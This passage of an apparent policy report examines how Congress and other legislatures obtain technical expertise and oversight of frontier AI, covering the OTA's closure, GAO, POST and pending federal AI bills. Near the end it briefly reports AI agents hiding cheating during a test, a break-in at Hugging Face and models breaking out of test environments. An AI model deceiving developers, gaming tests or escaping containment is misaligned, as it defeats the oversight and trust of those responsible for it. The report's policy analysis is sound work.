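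The main evidence that the OTA was partisan was a 1984 paper on missile defence in space. It concluded that a near-perfect shield, which Reagan hoped to build, was too remote a prospect to base policy on. The Pentagon asked the OTA to withdraw the paper, but the OTA refused. A conclusion that embarrasses a president is not in itself biased, and half of the board that governed the OTA were Republicans. Still, the episode made the office lasting enemies. At the 2019 hearing, Representative Bill Posey quoted a Heritage Foundation report's accusation that the paper had revealed defence secrets.

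### What happened to the witness lists

The strongest evidence on what Congress lost when the OTA closed comes from the House's witness lists. Ban and colleagues noticed that some committees had used the OTA far more than others. Between 1990 and 1995, the Small Business Committee requested one report, compared with 55 for the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. The researchers treated these two heavy users as the group affected by the closure and compared them with the other House committees.

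The study used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the affected group over the same period. If every committee was inviting fewer professors in the late 1990s, the subtraction removes that shared trend and leaves only the change specific to heavy users of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The method assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel paths if the OTA had survived. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the paths were parallel before the closure.

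The outcome was the share of witnesses from universities and think tanks. The table shows how much the gap between the two groups had changed since 1987–88.

| Congress | Change in the gap, in percentage points | As a share of the 7.3% average before 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| 1989–90 | +0.1 | Not distinguishable from zero |
| 1991–92 | +0.4 | Not distinguishable from zero |
| 1993–94 | +0.6 | Not distinguishable from zero |
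| 1995–96 | −4.6 | −63% |
| 1997–98 | −1.7 | −24% |
| 1999–2000 | −3.7 | −51% |

The gap barely changed before 1995, which supports the assumption, and then the heavy users fell behind. The researchers report a drop of "at least" 24 percent, which is the smallest of the three later figures. With about ten witnesses at an average hearing, that drop amounts to one fewer researcher in every six hearings, and the largest drop amounts to nearly one fewer in every two.

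The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) seems to have helped congressional committees find and use outside experts. Its staff knew which scientists worked on a subject and could help a committee sort through their disagreements. This may explain why committees did not invite more outside experts after they lost their own.

The main difficulty is that the new majority also cut committee staff by about a third in 1995. The cuts were made in every committee, so the subtraction removes any effect they had on all committees equally. But they may have hurt the two heavy users more, because finding and preparing a suitable physicist usually takes more work than inviting a trade association. Ban and colleagues suggest that the staff cuts help explain why the committees could not make up for the loss of the OTA. Their estimate is therefore best read as the effect of losing the OTA while short of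 staff, since it cannot separate the two.

The affected group had only two committees, so anything else that happened to them could distort the result. In 1995, for example, the House renamed the Energy and Commerce Committee and moved some of its subjects elsewhere. The researchers adjusted for the subject of each hearing, which partly addresses this problem. Their outcome measure is also only a proxy, because a committee with fewer professors on its witness list may still have heard from them in private.

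### What Congress uses instead

GAO has come closest to replacing the OTA. In 2019 it set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team with 49 staff. By December the team had more than 70, and its head, Tim Persons, told the House committee that he planned to expand it to 140. By 2026 it had more than 100. The team writes full assessments and single-page explainers, and since 2019 its assessments have included policy options, as the OTA's did.

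Blair argued that the team lacked the features that had made the OTA credible. It involved fewer outside experts, and GAO's own staff did most of the reviewing. Most of its assessments had not begun with a formal request from the responsible committees, and none had been requested by both parties in both chambers.

GAO's auditing work may also get in the way of its technology assessments. Auditors judge what agencies have already done, while technology assessors try to anticipate what is coming. The National Academy of Public Administration, which studied the question for Congress in 2019, heard that agency scientists might not speak freely to GAO if its auditors could later use what they said. It advised GAO to keep the technology team as separate as possible. Persons replied that GAO had been doing forward-looking work for almost two decades.

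Unlike the OTA, GAO can compare a technology with the record of the federal programme that paid for it, and it has broad rights to see agencies' documents. But it has no general right to a private company's records, so its analysts could explain OpenAI's logs to a committee, though they could not force the company to hand them over. The OTA's board, by contrast, could issue subpoenas by majority vote under the 1972 Act that created the office. Congress never repealed the Act, so the office still exists in law but has no money or staff.

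Fellowship schemes bring technical people into Congress faster. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places experts in Congress and federal agencies. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, trains mid-career conservative staff. Fellows can work directly with the person drafting a bill, which is an advantage over outside reports. But most leave after about a year, and critics say many of these schemes have links to the technology industry. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, who thinks the fellowships do good on balance, asked Transformer why Congress relies on private money for expertise when it "can just hire it itself".

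Congressional staff often have no scientific training, partly because Congress cannot match what AI companies pay and partly because its offices tend to promote from within, so staff often begin as interns. Laura Manley of Harvard's Kennedy School, whose team consulted more than 140 people on the problem, told the 2019 hearing that Congress needed both an expert agency and better staff. Better staff matter because someone in the member's office has to judge between experts when they disagree.

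Companies fill much of the gap in technical expertise. In 2025 Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $48 million on lobbying, slightly more than the Office of Technology Assessment's last annual budget in today's money. Not all of that lobbying concerned AI, but the comparison shows that Congress could afford a similar source of independent advice.

### The British approach

The UK Parliament kept its equivalent, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), which started in 1989 with outside donations. Parliament took over its funding in 1993 and made it permanent in 2001. MPs, peers and outside scientists sit on its board. POST is best known for its four-page briefings, which outside experts review. Doctoral students on three-month fellowships write many of them, which keeps costs low and gives Parliament a steady supply of people who know the latest research.

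Select committees can also appoint specialist advisers, usually academics, whom they pay by the day. An adviser can suggest witnesses, propose questions and check the draft report for mistakes. The committee gets this help during the inquiry, whereas an OTA report might have arrived a year too late. But an adviser usually leaves after one inquiry, and the committee loses most of what that person knew about which answers to distrust.

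Nobody can repeat the American comparison in Britain, because Parliament has never closed POST. A 2017 study of how Parliament uses research, which POST staff helped conduct, relied on interviews, a survey and observation of committees. These methods can show what members and officials find useful, but not whether a briefing changed a decision.

Germany's Bundestag also kept its technology assessment office, which published a study of generative AI about six months after ChatGPT's launch. The AI commission had disbanded by then, so it could not update its own report.

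| Arrangement | Who chooses the subject | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTA, until 1995 | Committees, with a two-party board | Panels of people who disagreed, and outside review | Slow, and few committees used it heavily |
| GAO's technology team | GAO and Congress | Access to federal records | Sits inside an audit agency |
| Congressional Research Service | Any member or committee | Fast answers on any subject | Little original study of new technologies |
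| Fellowships | The member's office | Help while staff draft a bill | Short stays and outside funders |
| POST | Its board | Short, reviewed briefings | Little evidence of effects on decisions |
| Specialist advisers in Britain | The committee | Help during the inquiry | Expertise leaves with the adviser |

### The fight over GAO's money

GAO, the best-funded of these arrangements, has become the most exposed to budget cuts. In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025) proposed cutting GAO's budget from $811.9 million to $415.4 million. GAO had asked for $934 million. Two weeks later, the Senate Appropriations Committee voted to keep the budget unchanged, according to Roll Call's *Appropriators advance Legislative Branch bill without GAO cuts* (2025). The law President Trump signed in November 2025, at the end of a government shutdown,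 did not include the cut.

House Republicans tried again in 2026 to cut GAO's budget. In May the committee approved $611.9 million for the next fiscal year, $200 million below the existing level (Bloomberg Government, *House Committee Advances $7.3 Billion Legislative Branch Bill*, 2026). A Democratic amendment to give GAO more money failed by 27 votes to 33. A newer version of the bill, from mid-November, would instead raise GAO's budget by nearly 6 percent, to roughly $860 million (Heller, *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*, 2026).

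GAO had investigated whether the Trump administration was unlawfully withholding money that Congress had approved, and the White House resented it. The House bill would also stop GAO from suing over withheld money unless Congress first passed a resolution, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026). The dispute has little to do with technology, but a cut of that size would be hard to make without affecting the technology team. Putting technology assessment in an audit agency exposes it to opponents of the agency's other work, though the OTA had few defenders as a small separate agency.

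### Three bills to rebuild expertise

On October 29, 2026, Representative Mark Takano and four colleagues, including the Republican Jay Obernolte, introduced a bill to replace the OTA with a Congressional Office of Technology. The office would have to answer questions within two weeks and could also do longer assessments. Scientists and engineers on leave from universities, research groups or companies could work there for up to a year. It would coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service to avoid duplicating their work, according to Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*.

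Staff on leave would bring current knowledge. But an engineer who expects to return to an AI company in a few months may hesitate to criticise it, so the office would have the same main problem as fellowships.

The bill does not specify funding. The most recent request to revive the office was for $6 million, about an eighth of the OTA's final budget in today's money. At the OTA's cost per employee, that would pay for fewer than 20 people. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks a modern equivalent would need closer to $100 million. Similar bills have failed before, and this one will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it.

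The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology has drafted two bills. One, the *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026*, would write GAO's technology team into law for ten years and give it $13.4 million a year. The head of GAO can currently shrink or close the team without asking Congress. Under the bill, the team would have to tell members at the start of each Congress which subjects it could analyse for them, and it would run a fellowship programme.

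The other draft, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), would create a Congressional Science and Technology Advisor. The adviser would give monthly briefings, help committees recruit technical staff, and lend them people from the adviser's office. The National Academy of Public Administration had recommended a similar post in 2019. Either chamber could remove the adviser by its own vote, so an adviser whose findings angered the House majority might not last long. When the OTA refused the Pentagon's request in 1984, it had the support of a board drawn from both parties and both chambers.

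The commission's drafts would build on GAO, while Takano's bill would create something new. The Ash Center's *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, a Harvard paper, favours doing both. At the 2019 hearing, Michael McCord, who had worked on the National Academy of Public Administration's study, also recommended a combination, but with a small advisory office instead of a full OTA. He doubted that a revived OTA would last, because Congress had chosen for 25 years not to fund it.

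### Do members want the advice?

Erica Goldman of the Federation of American Scientists, which supports Takano's bill, thinks getting members to use technical advice will be harder than supplying it. In her view, the OTA closed because too few members had ever used it. She draws on research by David Cash, William Clark and colleagues, who found that advice influences decisions only when people see it as credible, legitimate and relevant to a choice they face. Efforts to improve one of these qualities usually weaken the others. Goldman argues that the OTA was seen as credible and legitimate but never became relevant enough to members' daily work.

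The request figures partly support her, since a few committees made most of the requests. But they also show that some committees depended on the OTA, and in 1995 a majority of the House voted to save it. Low demand probably made the OTA an easy target for leaders who wanted to cut something, but it does not explain why they wanted to cut.

Demand for advice on AI now looks stronger. Samuel Hammond, the chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, told Transformer that congressional staff often come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction. These staff need help within days, often with a bill that a company's lobbyist has already drafted, and may not have time to read a long assessment. McCord likewise warned members in 2019 that no new agency could give them more hours in the day.

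The two-week deadline in Takano's bill is a sensible response and might win the new office regular users. But the OTA earned members' trust by assembling panels of people who disagreed and sending drafts to outside reviewers, and two weeks is too short for either. The new office would need to build that trust with its longer studies, which would cost far more than $6 million.

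## What makes an inquiry's results last?

A committee with good advisers can still lose track of a subject once it has published its report. Members move to other committees, staff take other jobs, and nobody may check whether an agency or company did what it promised. Researchers have measured what happens after a report mainly by counting the recommendations that governments adopted or the faults that came back. Most of this work concerns government agencies, which depend on legislators for money and legal powers, so it applies only loosely to AI developers, which do not.

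### How often governments take a committee's advice

*Selective Influence* (2011), by Meg Russell and Meghan Benton of University College London, traced what became of recommendations made by House of Commons select committees. They studied the work from 1997 to 2010 of seven committees, each of which follows one government department, and interviewed more than 50 people in Parliament and government. According to the Nuffield Foundation, which funded the study, they estimated that select committees as a whole issued almost 1,500 reports in that time, with about 19,000 recommendations and conclusions addressed to central government, or roughly 13 per report.

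The British government adopted about 40 percent of House of Commons select committee recommendations, according to the teaching site BritPolitics. Many of these were easy to accept, since about two-fifths of all recommendations called for a small change at most, and only a fifth concerned flagship policies. But ministers also carried out a third of the recommendations that called for a significant change, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *House of Commons select committees influence policy by 'generating fear'*.

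A committee can raise the share of its recommendations that the government accepts by asking for what ministers already plan to do, and this measure gives no credit for an idea that a later government takes up. Caygill lists several researchers who doubt such counts, and also describes Hawes's 1993 study of environmental policy. The government accepted 60 percent of the recommendations in that study, but Hawes still concluded that committees' influence is not always visible and can be slow.

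Russell and Benton thought that committees might have more influence through fear than through recommendations. Officials increasingly considered how a decision would look if a committee examined it. Counting recommendations would miss this effect, but the evidence for it comes mostly from interviews, and people who work with committees may overrate their influence.

Committees also seem to have more influence on subjects outside a government's main priorities. Between 2010 and 2015 the Commons Justice Committee changed policy mostly through inquiries into niche subjects or ones that ministers had not yet taken up, and it had less effect on the government's flagship reforms. If the same is true of technology, the best time for an inquiry is before a government's economic plans depend on the industry.

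### Whether faults come back after a hearing

*Congress in the Administrative State*, by the legal scholar Brian Feinstein, examines whether US agencies' faults are less likely to recur after a hearing. Feinstein collected more than 14,000 "infractions", meaning agency actions that could have been the subject of a hearing, and compared those that got one with otherwise similar ones that did not. Infractions that got a hearing were 18.5 percent less likely to recur. If 40 out of 100 would normally recur, about 33 would recur after a hearing.

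This is the most direct evidence that hearings change behaviour, but committees choose their targets. Feinstein found that hearings were most likely when the preferences of Congress, the committee and the agency made the threat of new legislation credible. An agency facing a credible threat might have fixed the problem anyway, and comparing similar faults cannot fully rule that out. The result also doesn't show whether members learned anything, since an agency may correct a fault because it dislikes being questioned.

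Feinstein's study is hard to apply to AI companies for two reasons. Congress can cut an agency's budget, but it can threaten a company only with legislation, and its record on social media makes that threat less convincing. Feinstein also relied on a long list of known faults, and nobody has a comparable list for frontier developers.

Ban and Hill (2023) looked for a measure of agencies' performance that did not depend on party politics. They chose improper payments, which are payments that an agency should not have made or made in the wrong amount. Because the errors are in dollars, researchers can compare agencies and see whether errors fall after a hearing. The measure suits benefit programmes better than safety regulators, because an agency can pay every bill correctly and still miss a dangerous product. *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* notes that almost all earlier research recorded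 when and how Congress conducts oversight but did not ask whether it works.

### When committees pay attention

Robert McGrath charted oversight hearings from 1947 to 2006, according to MacDonald (2023). McGrath (2012) found that, under certain conditions, the amount of oversight depended on a committee's expertise and its ideological distance from the executive. *How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight in the post-Trump era* (Reynolds and Maehr, 2023) reports that committees pay less attention to the executive branch when their own party holds the White House.

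*Retrospective Congressional Oversight and the Dynamics of Legislative Influence over the Bureaucracy* (MacDonald and McGrath, 2016) found one exception. Committees also look back at an opposing president's policies once a friendly president takes over and can change them. The executive's handling of AI may therefore get close attention from the Democratic Congress that begins in January 2027, and perhaps more if a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028.

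These studies show when committees hold hearings, but not whether they are any good. They also leave out letters, staff interviews and reports, which is partly why *Keeping tabs on the executive* found oversight more frequent and varied than scholars had assumed. For AI companies, the main lesson is that attention rises and falls with party politics, so information that arrives only when a chair asks for it will stop when the chair changes.

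### Seven ways to keep an inquiry going

The simplest way to make an inquiry's results last is to give the government a duty to reply. British ministers undertake to answer a select committee's report within two months. When the Public Accounts Committee, which examines spending, makes recommendations, the government responds to each one, stating whether it agrees and giving a target date if it accepts. This forces officials to take a position, but agreeing commits them to little if nobody checks later whether they acted.

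Tracking recommendations helps an inquiry's results last. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) lists each of its recommendations in a public database until the agency has acted or GAO gives up on it. In recent years agencies have carried out 70 to 80 percent of them within four years, well above the 40 percent for British committees, though GAO's recommendations tend to be narrower. Since 2020 the Commons health committee has also had a panel of outside experts grade ministers on whether they kept their own promises.

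Return hearings let members compare a promise with its results. In 2018 the Commons Home Affairs Committee investigated the Windrush scandal, in which the British government had treated long-settled residents, many of them from the Caribbean, as illegal immigrants. Ministers promised compensation. The committee returned to the subject in 2021 and found that fewer than 6 percent of an estimated 15,000 eligible people had received any. It wanted ministers to take the scheme away from the Home Office, which had caused the problem, but they refused.

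When the law requires a report, legislators keep getting the information even if no committee asks for it. In 1975 and 1976 a Senate select committee under Frank Church exposed decades of abuses by US intelligence agencies. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act followed in 1978, and it still requires the attorney general to tell Congress each year how many surveillance orders the government sought and obtained. But accurate totals can leave out important facts. After 2001 a single order could cover the phone records of millions of people, and the annual totals did not show this.

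An expiry date helped Congress act after the public learned in 2013 of orders to collect phone records in bulk. The orders relied on a section of the Patriot Act that Congress had set to expire, so officials who wanted to keep it needed new votes by June 2015. Congress renewed the section but ended the bulk collection of phone records. A deadline works only if lawmakers can agree, and in March 2020 they could not, so the section lapsed.

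A new regulator can keep collecting information for decades. From 1933 Ferdinand Pecora, counsel to a Senate inquiry into the 1929 stock market crash, questioned the country's leading bankers. In 1934 Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and publicly traded companies still have to file regular reports with it. President Roosevelt had promised to regulate the markets before Pecora's best-known hearings, so Pecora probably strengthened the law more than he caused it. The SEC is the closest precedent for frontier AI because it gets its information from private-sector companies.

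Whistleblower protections help when a required report leaves something out. In early 2002 congressional investigators found a memo in which Sherron Watkins, an Enron executive, had warned the energy company's chairman about its accounts. That July the Sarbanes-Oxley Act barred publicly traded companies from punishing employees who report suspected fraud. Few employees who filed complaints under the Act in its early years won. The Act also might not protect an engineer who reported poor security at an AI company, because it covers fraud.

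### What frontier developers already have to disclose

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, combines several of these devices. The largest AI developers must publish how they follow best practice for safety and report severe incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to TechBriefly's *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53* (2025). The law also protects employees who report dangers and lets the attorney general seek penalties. From 2027, the emergency office must send the legislature an anonymous yearly summary of the incidents, so members will learn how many happened and of what kind, but not which companies were involved.

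Much of this required companies to do what they had already promised. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 companies that had committed to publishing safety policies had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Companies also cannot opt out of a state law the way they could withdraw a voluntary policy.

California's SB 53 grew out of expert advice to the governor rather than a legislative inquiry. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required outside audits and a new state agency, but his veto message agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", according to *SB 53 APCP analysis* (2025), a California committee's briefing. He then convened a working group of AI experts. In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, rewrote SB 53 to include disclosure rules that drew on the group's recommendations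 (Office of Sen. Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The experts' advice led to the law as clearly as the advice of Germany's gene technology commission did, and much faster.

The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025. Developers must document their models, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy on copyright. Developers of the most capable models must also test for serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Members of the European Parliament have no automatic right to see those reports. The Parliament's special committee on AI deserves little direct credit for the rules, because it finished its work before ChatGPT appeared. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the EU then "scrambled to modify" its draft law.

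The United States has no equivalent federal law. New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's, and in early December the White House gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. A later administration could drop that requirement without asking Congress.

### Three federal bills

Members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI by December 4, 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

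| Bill | Information it would keep flowing | Who would check the models | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Safety plans, yearly audits, incident reports, and risks from models that companies use internally | Independent organisations that the regulator licenses | Introduced in July; a revised version is in preparation |
| MONITOR Act | Evidence for a government decision before each release | Independent organisations | Senator Adam Schiff announced its introduction on December 3 |
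| SAFE AI Act | Safety plans, incident reports, and test results from before a model's internal or public use | Government evaluators inside the companies | A discussion draft, with one Republican among its three sponsors |

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan details the reporting duties in the July version of the FRONTIER Act. The Act would cover anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They would have to publish a report on each new model they deployed and tell the regulator about critical safety incidents. Developers that had revenue above $50 million and had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would also have to publish a safety plan and undergo a yearly audit. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI over the same period, would have to give an independent verification organisation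 access to unredacted records at any time. If that organisation saw an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary.

Congress would receive much less of this information. The regulator would receive the incident reports, and state attorneys general could request them. Committees would get a copy of each emergency order restricting a model, a report every six months on the use of these orders, and a yearly GAO study of the verification organisations. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had a much broader right to information.

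The definition of an incident could also leave gaps. It covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only "outside a designed evaluation". OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating during a test, so that clause might not have covered it. The company would probably have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face as a loss of control, which the definition lists separately. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal might also have counted, but the report would have gone to Washington.

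The July version would have let the Commerce Secretary appoint the regulator. Feinstein (2019), in *Designing Executive Agencies for Congressional Influence*, found that agencies whose leaders need Senate confirmation get more attention from congressional overseers. This may be partly because the Senate insists on confirming the heads of agencies it already cares about. Still, a confirmation hearing would let senators question each new regulator.

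Several earlier protections were added and then dropped as the text changed. The *Great American AI Act*, a broad draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Trahan released in June, protected whistleblowers, but the July bill dropped that protection, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) pointed out that the June draft could also have overridden three state laws on frontier developers. The July bill targeted the same laws. Passing either one might have replaced a working source of information in California with a federal one that did not yet exist. None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws.

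Their sponsors were responding mostly to companies' own disclosures. According to LawAI, Trahan wrote that Anthropic's announcement of the hacking abilities of its Mythos model had persuaded her to back the June draft. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that after the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to the Act and get it through committee in September. Jacobs cited models that "break out of test environments" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Schiff had learned in private, through four years of talking to experts, companies and researchers. He described this in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) and doubted that everyone in Congress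 had done the same.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with five co-sponsors from both parties, and that the House sent it to two committees. Trahan released a summary of the revised version on November 19, with the full text still to come, according to Targeted News Service. Obernolte has not formally joined it. Like the children's safety bills, all three will have to start again when the new Congress meets in January. The SAFE AI Act's emergency power to halt models would begin almost at once, but most of its other duties would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed it early in 2027, lawmakers would not get most of the information until the second half of 2028.

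### Should legislators leave the learning to regulators?

Many supporters of AI regulation would prefer someone other than legislators to study the models. *Check Before Launch*, a paper from the centrist think tank Third Way, proposes that private auditors or the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation vet frontier models before release. Staff at either could run tests every week, while a legislative committee might return to the subject twice a year. They could also see confidential records without the risk that a legislator would read them out on television.

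Menashi argues in *Congressional Incentives and the Admin State* that Congress has structural reasons to leave policy to agencies and spend its time on oversight rather than lawmaking. Giving it more capacity could turn it into another bureaucracy. On this view, a legislature that hired its own AI testers would be creating a second regulator that itself needed supervision.

Legislators would be poor testers, but regulators and auditors can also be wrong for years. For example, a private contractor had held the federal contract to run the US organ transplant network since 1986 when a Senate investigation found serious failures in its work. The senators recommended opening the contract to competition. According to the Niskanen Center's *Investigating the investigators*, their report cited experts' estimates that its recommendations would allow 28,000 more transplants a year and save up to $40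 billion over a decade. Many of the recommendations became law in 2023. The estimates may have been optimistic, but without the inquiry the contractor would have had little reason to question its own performance.

Frontier AI could develop a similar problem. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would hire the organisations that assess them, so an assessor who was too strict might lose a client. The yearly GAO study would examine how independent the assessors were of the AI industry, but its value would depend on GAO's access to records. Under the July summary, assessors would get unredacted records, but the summary does not mention giving them to GAO. Its auditors might therefore have to judge the assessors' independence without seeing those records.
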